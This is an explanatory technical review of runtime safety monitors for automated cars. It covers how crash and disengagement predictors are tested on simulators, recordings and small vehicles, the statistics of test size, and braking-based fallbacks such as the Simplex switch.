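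This also means that ρ may respond only after the car has begun to go wrong. Averaging over 100 frames, or ten seconds at ten frames per second, adds further delay, and a mild disturbance would take most of those ten seconds to have its full effect. Computing everything from scratch took 525 milliseconds per prediction. The researchers estimate that the safety network could run alone in about 15 milliseconds while the anomaly scores update less often.

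The experiment measured whether the stated probabilities were accurate. It did not use them to slow or stop the car, and it did not report false alarms per hour. The car was also in danger unusually often, with between 29% and 57% of the frames in each test condition labelled unsafe. Moving uncertain predictions towards 50% works well at such rates, but it would greatly exaggerate the danger of most unfamiliar scenes on a road where one window in 10,000 precedes a failure. Engineers would therefore have to refit the correction on data with a realistic failure rate.

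## How monitors are tested on simulated and recorded driving

Researchers need crashes as well as ordinary driving to test a crash warning. Recordings of real cars contain almost no crashes. When a company tests an automated car on public roads, a safety driver at the wheel usually takes over before a dangerous situation becomes an accident. A simulator can produce hundreds of crashes, but a simulated car may not crash in the same situations as a real one.

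### Sources of test data

| Test data | What counts as a failure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with added weather or faults | The car collides or leaves the road | Images, traffic and physics are artificial |
| Recorded drives, such as the nuScenes dataset | The controller's output differs from the human's driving, or its planned path hits a recorded road user | The controller never drives the car |
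| Scenes rebuilt from real drives, as in AlpaSim | The car collides in the reconstruction | The images get worse away from the recorded route |
| Small physical vehicles | The vehicle leaves its track | Low speed and simple surroundings |
| Logs of human takeovers | Automated driving ends early | Nobody knows what would have happened next |

The definition of a correct alarm matters as much as the source. Dario and colleagues point out that detectors of novel inputs and detectors of wrong outputs often use the same methods and differ mainly in what they are for and how they are evaluated. In Cai and Koutsoukos's test with painted lines, for example, the monitor was always right when judged as a novelty detector but wrong about a third of the time when judged as a crash predictor.

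Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. They also want tests to cover every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may handle some threats much better than others. A good result in snow is weak evidence that a monitor will detect a faulty sensor, and testing both doesn't show whether it catches the controller's mistakes in familiar conditions.

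### Small errors on recordings

With recorded drives, researchers often count a failure when the controller's output differs too much from the human driver's. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) used three limits on the error in speed and steering angle, so the same driving model had three sets of failures, and each set required its own monitor.

The size of such an error is a poor guide to danger. Suppose a controller always steers 0.2 degrees too far to the left. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, this bends the path by tan(0.2°)/2.8, or about 0.00125 per metre. After a distance s, the car is off course by roughly

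½ × 0.00125 × s²

which is 1.6 metres after 50 metres, unless later commands correct it. A second controller might steer 2 degrees too far left in one frame and 2 degrees too far right in the next. Its error on recordings is ten times as large, but the errors mostly cancel out and the car stays near the middle of the lane. A monitor that perfectly predicted the recorded errors would raise its alarm on the wrong controller.

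*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) cites two studies that compared performance on recordings with driving performance. In one, networks with similar errors on recordings differed substantially in how well they drove. In the other, tests on recordings gave more optimistic results than closed-loop simulation, where small errors could build up into safety violations.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner VAD on 220 simulated routes. On average, VAD completed 55.7% of a route, and there were 117 collisions in total. The researchers then added software that adjusts VAD's planned path, rejects paths that come too close to other road users' predicted positions, and limits the car's speed. Route completion rose to 71.5% and collisions fell to 97. The added software changed how the car used VAD's output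 but not VAD itself, so VAD's error on any fixed recording would be the same in both tests, even though the number of collisions differed.

### Predicting takeovers of BMW test cars

Logs of human takeovers, also called disengagements, come from real cars driving in closed loop. In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) used three months of data from BMW research vehicles and reported predicting disengagements up to seven seconds in advance with more than 80% accuracy.

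*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) uses recordings from six months of drives on city streets and motorways near Munich, including drives in rain, snow and fog. The recordings contain 2,549 disengagements, some by the safety driver and others by the car's own safety system. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of ten-second clips from recordings without disengagements. The clips total just over 14 hours.

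The monitor receives the car's speed, steering angle, turning rate, and forward and sideways acceleration ten times a second. A recurrent network uses these values from the last three seconds to estimate the probability of a disengagement. Each clip lasts ten seconds, so the first estimate comes seven seconds before the disengagement. Unlike a novelty monitor, this network learns from examples of failure.

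*Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to the car's planned paths. A car approaching an obstacle may keep changing its plan while still driving straight, so the plans can reveal trouble before the motion does. Each plan covered the next three seconds with 30 points. In Kuhn's dissertation, the average bend in the plans was about 25 degrees in ordinary driving and above 45 degrees in the last four seconds before a disengagement.

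The table shows the dissertation's results, averaged over the last seven seconds of the clips.

| Monitor's input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Car's motion | 78.2% | 0.846 |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 83.6% | 0.917 |
| Disagreement among five steering networks | 63.1% | 0.635 |
| Disagreement between the car and one steering network | 56.6% | 0.578 |

The planned paths came from a slightly different set of drives, with 2,624 disengagements. On that set, the monitor based on the car's motion had an AUROC of 0.852, so the planned paths improved it by only 0.02. They helped most when the disengagement was still more than three seconds away. A monitor that combined motion, planned paths and images reached an accuracy of 89.1%. Even seven seconds ahead, it caught over 86% of disengagements with a false-alarm rate below 15%.

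Kuhn trained the steering networks in the bottom two rows separately, and none of them drove the car, so their disagreement doesn't measure the uncertainty of the controller that did. The last row is Kuhn's version of the method from *Arguing Machines*, which had predicted disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy. The drop to 56.6% suggests that a result from one fleet may not carry over to another.

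Kuhn's own monitors may also have learned to recognise difficult places. The cars drove more slowly on average in the clips that ended in disengagements. The motion monitor typically misclassified ordinary clips with slow driving and disengagements with fast driving, so Kuhn suggested that it had partly learned to associate low speed with failure. If safety drivers often take over at busy junctions, a monitor could score well by detecting junctions. A stricter test would compare disengagements with uneventful passes through the same junctions. The 2026 audit by Advani and colleagues tests latent-space monitors for this kind of confounding.

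Half of the clips ended in disengagements, a far higher share than on an ordinary drive. If one ten-second stretch in 1,000 ended in a disengagement, or about one every 2.8 hours, only about one in 175 of the combined monitor's alarms would be correct, assuming the same detection and false-alarm rates.

### Takeovers that prevent nothing

A disengagement is an imperfect label for danger. Simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that only about one in five of their reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). Some drivers take over more readily than others, and some manufacturers do not report takeovers they consider unnecessary.

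Automatic disengagements, in which the car's existing safety checks end the automated driving, cause another problem. A new monitor that predicts them well may only have learned to imitate those checks, including their false alarms. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that automatic disengagements made up about half of a sample that Waymo reported for 2014 to 2016.

Researchers can try to sort the takeovers by cause. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving a driving policy with data from its disengagements, simulates 1,000 possible future states for each nearby road user. It then checks whether the observed state had a probability below 0.01%. In one case, a pedestrian sped up when the model had predicted that they would give way. The method correctly identified 2,221 of 2,400 frames from casual takeovers, which were not caused by a policy failure. But these labels would be a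 poor test of a surprise monitor, because much the same score would produce both the labels and the alarms.

Takeover logs can also omit real failures, because a safety driver may not notice them in time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that better driving software probably makes drivers less able to step in when necessary. So a drop in takeovers could partly reflect less attentive drivers.

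### From a simulator to a physical car

Even checking whether a simulator produces a realistic number of crashes is difficult. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) estimated how often openpilot, an open-source driving system, would fail in simulation. The only real-world figures available for comparison were reported disengagement rates, which the paper used with strong caveats.

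Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella directly compared simulated and physical driving. They drove a DonkeyCar, one-sixteenth the size of a real car, around an 11-metre indoor track and built a matching track in a simulator. They trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each environment, and all six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

In these normal laps, the distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the two environments, but the distributions of lane position differed, and the physical car took a less smooth path. Uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout was also higher on the physical car, although the difference ranged from negligible for DAVE-2 to large for Epoch. Comparing only the steering commands would therefore have overstated how well the simulator reproduced the driving.

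The researchers then altered the camera images during the drive, using 19 effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. The table shows how many of each controller's 95 laps ended with the car off the track and unable to return.

| Controller | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 41 | 57 |
| Chauffeur | 46 | 66 |
| Epoch | 65 | 68 |

Changes in contrast, brightness and saturation produced the largest difference between the two environments, causing 21 of these severe failures in 45 simulated laps and 36 in 45 physical ones. Overall, 58% of the altered laps had the same severity score in both environments, 27% had a worse score with the physical car, and 15% had a worse score with the simulated one.

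The result was the opposite for adversarial images, to which Stocco and colleagues added a pattern computed to push the steering left or right. None of the 36 attacks did more harm to the physical car than to the simulated one, and 16 did less. Chauffeur failed under 8 of its 12 attacks in simulation but under none on the physical car. A simulator can therefore overstate one danger and understate another for the same controller.

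Uncertainty measured in simulation still helped predict when the physical car would fail. The simulated car completed 86 laps without a failure, but the physical car failed in 25 of the matching laps. Stocco and colleagues split the 86 laps at the median uncertainty measured in simulation. The physical car failed in 21 of the 42 laps with higher uncertainty and in only 4 of the 44 with lower uncertainty. The four failures in the lower group, which the score missed, were all severe. Stocco and colleagues describe this as missing just 5%, which matches 4 of all 86 laps, but those four were 19% of the 21 severe failures.

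These results suggest that a score's ranking of dangerous situations may transfer from simulation to a physical car better than its numerical values do. A developer could then choose a score in a simulator but would have to reset its threshold on the physical car. The evidence comes from one small track without traffic, where the car drove at no more than 1.4 metres per second and software added the fog and blur to the images.

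AlpaSim rebuilds scenes from real recordings, which makes the images more realistic. But a failing controller is likely to leave the recorded route, where visual faults in the rebuilt scene can raise the novelty score. This makes it hard to tell whether an alarm during a failure is correct.

### What would have happened without the alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm and the car brakes without crashing, the alarm may have prevented a crash, or the road may have been safe all along. The recording looks the same in both cases, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the car had not braked.

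In a simulator, researchers can run the same scene twice, once with the fallback connected and once without it. They can then distinguish four cases:

| Without fallback | With fallback | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | The fallback prevented the crash |
| Crash | Crash | The alarm was missing or late, or the fallback was too weak |
| No crash | No crash | Any alarm was unnecessary |
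| No crash | Crash | The fallback caused the crash |

A real drive provides only the middle column, so the top and third rows look the same. If every alarm followed by no incident counted as a success, a monitor that brakes constantly would look excellent.

One remedy on real roads is to run the monitor in shadow mode, where it computes its score and records its alarms without affecting the car. Engineers can then check what followed each alarm. This works well for measuring false alarms in ordinary driving, but less well for dangerous situations, because the safety driver will still intervene and again hide what would have happened otherwise.

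For those cases, engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator, remove the intervention and let the controller continue. The one-in-five estimate for Google and Waymo's takeovers came from simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. But the result depends on how the simulated road users behave. If simulated pedestrians always jump out of the way in time, nearly every takeover will look unnecessary. Engineers can rerun the simulation with slower and faster reactions to see whether the conclusion changes.

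### How many failures a test needs

Catching every failure in a small test is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a monitor misses a share q of failures, the probability that it catches n independent failures in a row is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A monitor that misses 5% would catch 20 in a row 36% of the time. To claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, a developer needs 0.95ⁿ to be at most 0.05. This requires

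n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

or 59 failures, all caught. The requirement rises quickly if the monitor misses any or if the target is stricter:

| Failures missed in the test | To claim under 10% missed | Under 5% | Under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Many tests of monitors are much too small to show, at 95% confidence, that a monitor misses at most 5% of the events it should catch. Yu and colleagues had only 9 unsafe paths in their main comparison. Even a monitor that caught all 9 could, at the same confidence level, miss up to 28% of such paths in general. Cai and Koutsoukos's monitors caught all 92 changes in their braking test, which is enough to meet the 5% limit, but only for heavier rain in one simulated scenario.

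On real roads, a car that failed once every 1,000 hours would take about 59,000 hours of driving to produce 59 failures. Estimating the false alarm rate takes much less driving. If the monitor ran silently for 300 hours without a false alarm, that would support a claim of fewer than one per 100 hours, provided that those hours represent the car's normal use.

### Neighbouring frames

This arithmetic assumes that failures are independent, but neighbouring video frames are far from independent. The 60 images from a two-second recording of one failure should therefore count as one failure.

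Kuhn's data show how much difference this makes. Each ten-second clip yielded 71 overlapping three-second samples, and the test set contained 255 clips before disengagements, or 18,105 samples. If the monitor catches 80%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points with 255 independent clips but only 0.6 points if one wrongly treats every sample as independent. For groups of m samples with correlation ρ between them, the effective number is

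n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.9, the 18,105 samples carry only about as much information as 283 independent ones. Failures can also be related to one another. SelfOracle's 526 labelled windows before misbehaviours came from 72 drives, in which a car could fail repeatedly at the same bend.

Randomly splitting correlated frames into training and test sets also causes problems, because almost every test image then has a near-copy in the training set. An autoencoder will reconstruct these test images unusually well, so a reconstruction-error threshold based on them will be too low and cause extra false alarms on a new drive. A network trained on past failures may memorize the building beside a takeover instead of learning what led to the takeover.

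All clips from one drive should go into the same set, whether training or test, because they can share the same weather, road and car. If a monitor has to work in new places, the test set should also contain roads that are absent from training. Adejumo and colleagues found that accuracy can fall sharply on new groups of scenes.

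## What the signals catch and what they miss

Most of the tests described so far made a controller fail by changing the scene, so a novelty score that only detected the change could appear to predict the failure. In September 2026, Advani and colleagues instead tested novelty scores on ordinary recordings. They monitored two trained networks: VAD, a planner, and LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes from seven cameras.

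### Novelty scores on ordinary recordings

The test of VAD used 5,119 frames from the nuScenes recordings reserved for evaluation. A frame counted as a failure if VAD's path for the next three seconds was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's, or if it hit a road user that the human's path avoided. VAD failed in 1,606 frames (31.4%).

The novelty scores were mixture scores on VAD's internal features. The other monitors were small networks trained on frames labelled as failures or successes. The command is the navigation instruction, such as "turn left".

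| What the monitor received | Learned from failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Front-camera features | No | 0.500 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | No | 0.526 |
| Vehicle state and command | Yes | 0.753 |
| Planned path and command | Yes | 0.815 |
| Planning features | Yes | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state, command and planned path | Yes | 0.900 |
| The same, with planning features | Yes | 0.890 |

The novelty scores did no better than chance, or barely better. VAD's internal features do contain information about failures, since a network trained to find it reached 0.844. Advani and colleagues reported no novelty score for the planning features, so part of the increase from 0.526 to 0.844 may come from better features rather than from learning from failures. But the best monitor used only 24 numbers, all available outside VAD, and adding the 512 planning features did not improve it.

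Vehicle state and planned path, each combined only with the command, did worse than the planning features. Anyone who tested just one of them would have concluded that the monitor needs access to the network's internals.

If a car could discard the 20% of plans that the monitor ranks as riskiest, the failure rate among the rest would fall from 31.4% to 20.0% with the planning features, and to 17.1% with vehicle state, command and path. A perfect ranking would lower it to 14.2%.

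### Speed, turns and other shortcuts

The gap between VAD's path and the human's depends on speed. If the human drives at 15 metres per second and VAD plans the same route 10% slower, the average gap over the six waypoints is 2.6 metres, which counts as a failure. At 5 metres per second the gap is 0.9 metres, which doesn't. Three seconds into the plan, VAD's position was more than 1 metre ahead of or behind the human's in 79.2% of the frames tested, but more than 1 metre to the side in only 31.5%. A monitor could therefore score well partly by responding to the car's speed.

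Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two labels that depend on the surroundings. The first marked paths that came within 1 metre of another road user (12.8% of frames). The planning features reached an AUROC of 0.705 on this label, and the monitor without them reached 0.703. The second marked paths that touched the edge of the road when the human's path did not (15.3%). The planning features reached 0.780 on this label, the monitor without them reached 0.818, and the two together reached 0.802. The planning features still added nothing, and passing too close to another road user was much harder to predict than departing from the human's path.

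A monitor can also score well on heading errors just by detecting turns, because these errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. When failure was defined as a planned direction of travel more than 10 degrees off, the planning features scored 0.910, but the command alone, which contains no information about the scene, scored 0.795.

Suppose 80% of frames show straight driving and the rest show turns, with heading errors in 2% of the straight frames and 40% of the turning frames. A monitor that gives every turn the same high score and every straight road the same low score would reach an AUROC of 0.85, but it would raise an alarm at every corner. In the audit, Advani and colleagues found that all the monitors were near chance at detecting heading errors on strongly curved paths. The effect was milder for sideways errors, where the best AUROC fell from 0.909 overall to about 0.70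 on strong curves.

### Better results for a map network

Novelty did better on LaneSegNet, where a failure meant that the predicted lanes were on average more than half a metre from the real ones. Novelty in the bird's-eye-view features reached an AUROC of 0.729 over 4,439 frames. The 15.9% of frames it flagged had an average error of 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for the rest. Monitors that learned from failures again did better, reaching 0.780 with internal features and 0.825 with only the predicted lanes. Using both gave 0.811.

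The difference may arise because a strange view makes lanes harder to draw, whereas the gap between VAD's path and the human's also depends on what the human decided to do. The score for VAD was also coarser, since it averaged over the whole bird's-eye view and so discarded where things were, while the score for LaneSegNet kept four regions separate. A finer summary might have raised VAD's 0.526. LaneSegNet's test also left out frames where no drawn lane matched a real one, which probably include some of its worst maps.

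The audit covers two networks, and all of its tests are open-loop. Its evaluation drives come from the same collection as the training drives, so it includes no deliberate distribution shift. It is good evidence that these novelty scores can't find VAD's mistakes in familiar conditions, but it doesn't test them in unfamiliar ones, such as the first snowfall. Its findings are therefore compatible with SelfOracle's results in bad weather.

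### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers have been testing monitors on the wrong task. In their view, a perfect monitor would respond to errors and not to novelty, raising an alarm whenever

f(x) ≠ Ω(x)

where f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) the correct one. This definition depends on the particular network, and it has a clear boundary. Novelty often has none. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs of animals and vehicles in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Nothing in these numbers marks the point where the photographs stop being familiar.

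They then used their knowledge of which test images were novel to simulate a perfect novelty monitor. They tested it with two kinds of network and 27 sets of novel images. In the most favourable case, where the novel images showed things outside the network's categories, the monitor still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. All of the missed errors were on familiar images.

The share of errors that a novelty monitor catches depends heavily on how many novel images the test contains. If a network is right on 93.7% of familiar images and wrong on every novel one, a perfect novelty monitor catches 94% of its errors when half of the images are novel, but only 14% when one in a hundred is. Everyday driving is probably closer to the second case.

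Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors and found that they ranked differently at detecting novelty than at detecting errors. All of their experiments used image classifiers. A classifier can't correctly name an animal outside its categories, but a car may steer safely around an animal its controller never saw in training, so novelty alarms would probably be wrong more often in driving.

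This argument is about how to judge monitors, not how to build them, and the monitors in these tests had no examples of failures to learn from. Training on failures is a further step, and a serious objection to it is that the monitor learns only from recorded failures and may classify an unforeseen kind of failure as safe driving. A novelty score needs no examples of failures, so it might at least detect a hazard that nobody anticipated.

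Dario, Guérin and colleagues run a novelty check before the network and an error check after it. They also classify scores on the network's internal features as error monitors, because an unusual value can come either from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

### RiskMonitor

Xiong and colleagues trained their collision predictor, RiskMonitor, on examples of failures while keeping the planner's weights fixed. The recordings included where other road users went next, so the researchers could label each planned path by whether it would come within 1 metre of another road user.

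The simpler version of the monitor receives the planner's internal features for its own path and for each road user. The full version also receives each road user's predicted positions relative to the planned path. It computes a risk score for every road user and adds the highest one to its overall estimate, since a collision with any one of them is a failure. The table gives the AUROC on nuScenes for four planners.

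| Monitor | UniAD | VAD | GenAD | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskMonitor, full version | 0.903 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.908 |
| RiskMonitor, internal features only | 0.824 | 0.851 | 0.873 | 0.876 |
| Overlap between planned and predicted paths | 0.786 | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| The same rule with five retrained planners | 0.815 | 0.700 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.640 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

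The results partly support the audit, because the biggest gain came from the planner's predictions and not its internal features. But every version of RiskMonitor kept the internal features, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions would have done as well alone. The result for VAD is also harder to reconcile with the audit. RiskMonitor reached 0.851 using only VAD's internal features, while Advani and colleagues got about 0.70 from them for a similar label. The two studies defined the label and trained their monitors differently, but the gap is large enough that a better monitor might have changed the audit's conclusion.

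Xiong and colleagues also counted whole episodes instead of frames. The full version caught 34% to 54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the planner, with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. The recordings total only 50 minutes, which is far too short to measure a false-alarm rate that passengers might tolerate.

RiskMonitor also inherits some of the planner's mistakes. In 11% to 21% of the collisions, the planner had not detected the object the car hit. For all four planners, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the simpler version caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others.

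In a closed-loop simulator with deliberately dangerous scenes, the car braked to a standstill whenever the full version of RiskMonitor raised an alarm. This cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%, compared with 33.3% for the simple overlap rule. RiskMonitor nearly eliminated collisions with stationary obstacles (36.6% to 0.6%) but helped much less when another vehicle approached head-on (85.2% to 55.6%). Because every scene was dangerous, the test provides little evidence about how often the monitor would stop the car needlessly. The monitor had also trained on the same three kinds of collision in other scenes, so the test doesn't show whether it would catch unforeseen failures.

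### EvoEye

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) compared EvoEye, a monitor that learns from failures, with a novelty score computed from the same signals. They ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. Apollo is a chain of modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, rather than a single network. EvoEye uses the modules' messages from the last five frames, a quarter of a second, to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. The novelty score came from an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle and trained on the same kinds of messages from frames without collisions.

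| Monitor | Highway: AUROC | Highway: unsafe frames caught | Junction: AUROC | Junction: unsafe frames caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEye, first version | 0.774 | 48.9% | 0.918 | 64.8% |
| Autoencoder | 0.579 | 11.1% | 0.714 | 23.4% |
| Time to collision | 0.558 | 0% | 0.857 | 35.0% |

The researchers set the thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The published precision implies that the actual rate on the highway was about 7% for both learned monitors. At the junction, it was about 5% for EvoEye and 9% for the autoencoder, even though the autoencoder caught far less.

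EvoEye warned of all 25 highway collisions, with a median lead time of 4.2 seconds. But its precision over whole runs implies that it also raised an alarm in about 42 of the 50 runs that ended without a collision.

The second half of the study bears on unforeseen failures. After the first training, the researchers scored each simulated run x by the monitor's average error,

f(x) = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

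where ŷᵢ is the predicted risk for frame i, and yᵢ is 1 if a collision followed within three seconds and 0 otherwise. They then spent six hours simulating new runs, concentrating on variations of those where the errors were large or uneven, and retrained the monitor as they went.

The improved monitor caught 31% of the unsafe highway frames that the first version had missed, and 48% of those at the junction. With six hours of random runs, the shares were only 14% and 39%. Random runs even lowered the share of unsafe frames caught in the ordinary highway test, from 48.9% to 42.6%. Extra runs barely changed the autoencoder's results.

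More than half of the missed frames therefore remained undetected, even though the new runs were variations on the same two scenarios. A kind of failure that the developers had not thought to simulate would presumably be even harder to detect. A stricter test would be to train the monitor on the highway and try it at the junction, but Cheng and colleagues report no such test. Monitors trained on failures clearly outperform novelty scores on known kinds of failure. It remains plausible that novelty scores help with unknown kinds, but neither RiskMonitor's tests nor EvoEye's show that they do.

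### When a better controller weakens its monitor

The share of failures a monitor catches also depends on which failures the controller produces. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this in the CARLA simulator. They saved a learned controller at five stages of training and ran each version through the same 2,400 scenarios with the same monitor, which used a laser scanner and hand-written rules to trigger emergency braking.

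They called the share of crashes that the monitor prevents its coverage, so that

crash rate with monitor = crash rate without monitor × (1 − coverage)

The table converts their results for the second and fifth versions into crashes per 100 kilometres.

| Traffic | Controller | Without monitor | Prevented by monitor | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Version 2 | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| Normal | Version 5 | 29 | 17 | 12 |
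| Twice as many vehicles | Version 2 | 69 | 52 | 17 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Version 5 | 51 | 31 | 20 |

In normal traffic, further training removed 21 crashes per 100 kilometres, but the monitor then prevented 21 fewer crashes over the same distance. Nearly all the crashes that training removed were ones the monitor would have prevented anyway. In heavier traffic, version 5 crashed 26% less than version 2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more when both did.

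The monitor's coverage can fall as the controller improves if both handle the same situations well. For example, further training might teach the controller to brake for a stopped car in plain view, which the laser scanner also detects. More of the remaining failures are then ones the monitor also misses, such as a vehicle that cuts across too late for emergency braking. A developer who assumed that coverage stayed the same would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for version 5, averaged over all traffic conditions, but the actual figure was 0.174.

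Terrosi and colleagues claim that the effect can occur, not that it is common. Their controllers crashed every few kilometres, and the experiment did not allow the monitor to cause crashes. With the monitor, version 5 was also safer than version 1 in all four traffic conditions, so better training did not always make the monitored controller less safe.

The same thing could happen to a novelty score, although this experiment used a different kind of monitor. If a developer adds the snowy drives that triggered alarms to the training data, the controller might learn to drive in snow. The remaining failures would then be mostly mistakes in familiar scenes, where novelty was useless on VAD. But a better controller's failures are not always harder to detect. SelfOracle caught a larger share of failures for Chauffeur than for the two controllers that drove worse. Because a detection rate measured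 with one version of a controller may not apply to the next, developers have to test the monitor and controller together after every update.

### Failure types against signal types

The table below combines these results with those from earlier sections. "Measured" means that an experiment tested that kind of signal on that kind of problem, in simulation, on recordings or on a small vehicle. "Reasoned" means that the entry follows from how the signal works. The percentages come from different tests with different false-alarm rates, so they can't be used to rank the signals. Some count detected conditions rather than predicted failures. For ordinary scenes, the disagreement results come from deliberately faulty controllers. No experiment isolated slow drift, so that whole row is reasoned.

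| Failure type | Novelty | Surprise | Disagreement | Check of the action | Monitor trained on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | Measured: SelfOracle caught 77%, with many false alarms | Reasoned: rises as the weather changes, then fades | Measured: ensembles caught 89% to 100% in simulation | Reasoned: works while the checking model can still make out the road | Reasoned: works if the training failures include such weather |
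| Sensor fault | Measured: flagged all frames with wrong white balance | Measured: helped a controller reject corrupted inputs | Measured: an ensemble caught 31% to 37% under image filters on a rover | Reasoned: fails if the check relies on the same sensor | Reasoned: works for kinds of fault in its training data |
| Odd object | Measured: feature distance flagged 48% of odd scenes | Reasoned: responds to sudden movement, less to a stationary object | Measured: an ensemble caught 11% in changed surroundings on a rover | Measured: caught 77% of wrong reactions in generated clips | Reasoned: weak if the planner does not detect the object |
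| Ordinary scene misjudged | Measured: close to chance on VAD | Reasoned: stays low if the world model predicts the result of the bad action | Measured: 22% in one study, over 90% in another | Measured: flagged 7 of 9 unsafe paths | Measured: AUROC of about 0.90 for paths too close to others |
| Slow drift | Reasoned: late, once the view becomes unusual | Reasoned: stays low in each single frame | Reasoned: stays low if all versions drift alike | Reasoned: works if the check includes the position in the lane | Reasoned: works if the input covers several seconds and the training data include drift |

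## From alarm to safe fallback

An alarm prevents a crash only if the car has an alternative that is safer in the current scene than the controller's plan, and enough time to carry it out.

### The stopping sum

The simplest fallback is to brake to a standstill. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the distance this takes as

d = vτ + v²/(2a) + m

where v is the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, a the deceleration and m a safety margin. Or's example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 metres. It needs 0.95 metres. If something blocks its view and its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it should not continue at that speed, however confident its controller is.

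A car at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 20/4 = 5 seconds and 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. Each second of delay adds 20 metres. Suppose that a stationary obstacle is 60 metres ahead, and leave out the margin:

| Delay before braking | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 m | Stops 10 metres short |
| 0.5 s | 60 m | Stops at the obstacle |
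| 1 s | 70 m | Hits it at 8.9 m/s |
| 2 s | 90 m | Hits it at 15.5 m/s |
| 3 s | 110 m | Hits it at 20 m/s |

A late alarm can still reduce the damage. With one second of delay, the car hits the obstacle with only a fifth of its original kinetic energy.

By this measure, the four seconds of warning required in SelfOracle's tests were enough, since a stop at 4 m/s² from the simulator's top speed takes 3.4 seconds. The braking test by Cai and Koutsoukos left much less room. At 97 kilometres per hour, their car would travel 25 metres during the detection delay and another 91 while braking at 4 m/s², but it started only about 100 metres from the stationary vehicle. Even if the heavy rain had begun at the start of the approach, the car would have had to brake at nearly 5 m/s² after the alarm to stop in time.

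Bad weather also increases stopping time and distance. If snow halves the available deceleration to 2 m/s², a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 10 seconds and 100 metres to stop. A novelty monitor that responds to snow therefore tends to raise its alarm when braking is least effective.

### Slowing down in unfamiliar places

A gentler fallback is to keep driving, but more cautiously. In familiar surroundings, Richter and Roy's vision-guided robot used a neural network to predict collisions. When an autoencoder flagged the camera image as too unlike the training data, the robot stopped using the network and reverted to a safe baseline behaviour.

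Without learned predictions, a robot is safe only if it can stop within the space its sensors have shown to be free. It must slow down sharply before a blind corner, where that space ends. A network trained on similar corridors can predict that the space beyond the corner is probably clear, which allows a faster turn. Richter and Roy's robot drove 50% faster than the safe baseline in familiar types of environment and fell back to the baseline's speed in novel ones.

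A false alarm therefore slowed this robot by a third but did not leave it stranded. The robot could also collect training data safely in the new place, so that the network could later be used there too. A car usually loses more when it switches to its fallback and, unlike a small indoor robot, it risks being hit from behind by another vehicle.

Switching to cautious driving can still come too late. If the network has already taken the robot into a corner too fast to stop within the free space, no safe action is left.

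### Keeping a way out

The Simplex arrangement from control engineering provides a safe fallback. It consists of a high-performance controller, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The high-performance controller drives most of the time. The switch must hand over control while the simpler controller can still recover.

Suppose the simple controller brakes at 4 m/s² and the switch decides ten times a second. At 20 m/s, the car needs 50 metres to stop and travels 2 metres between decisions. If an obstacle is 53 metres ahead, the learned controller can hold its speed for one more step. At 51 metres, the switch has to hand over to the simple controller immediately, because by the next decision the obstacle would be 49 metres away and the car could no longer stop in time.

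This rule works regardless of why the learned controller makes a mistake. A novelty score can't replace it, because the score doesn't measure how much room is left. But the switch needs the obstacle's position. If that position comes from the same network that missed a fallen tree, the switch won't hand control to the simple controller, which wouldn't brake for the tree even if it took over.

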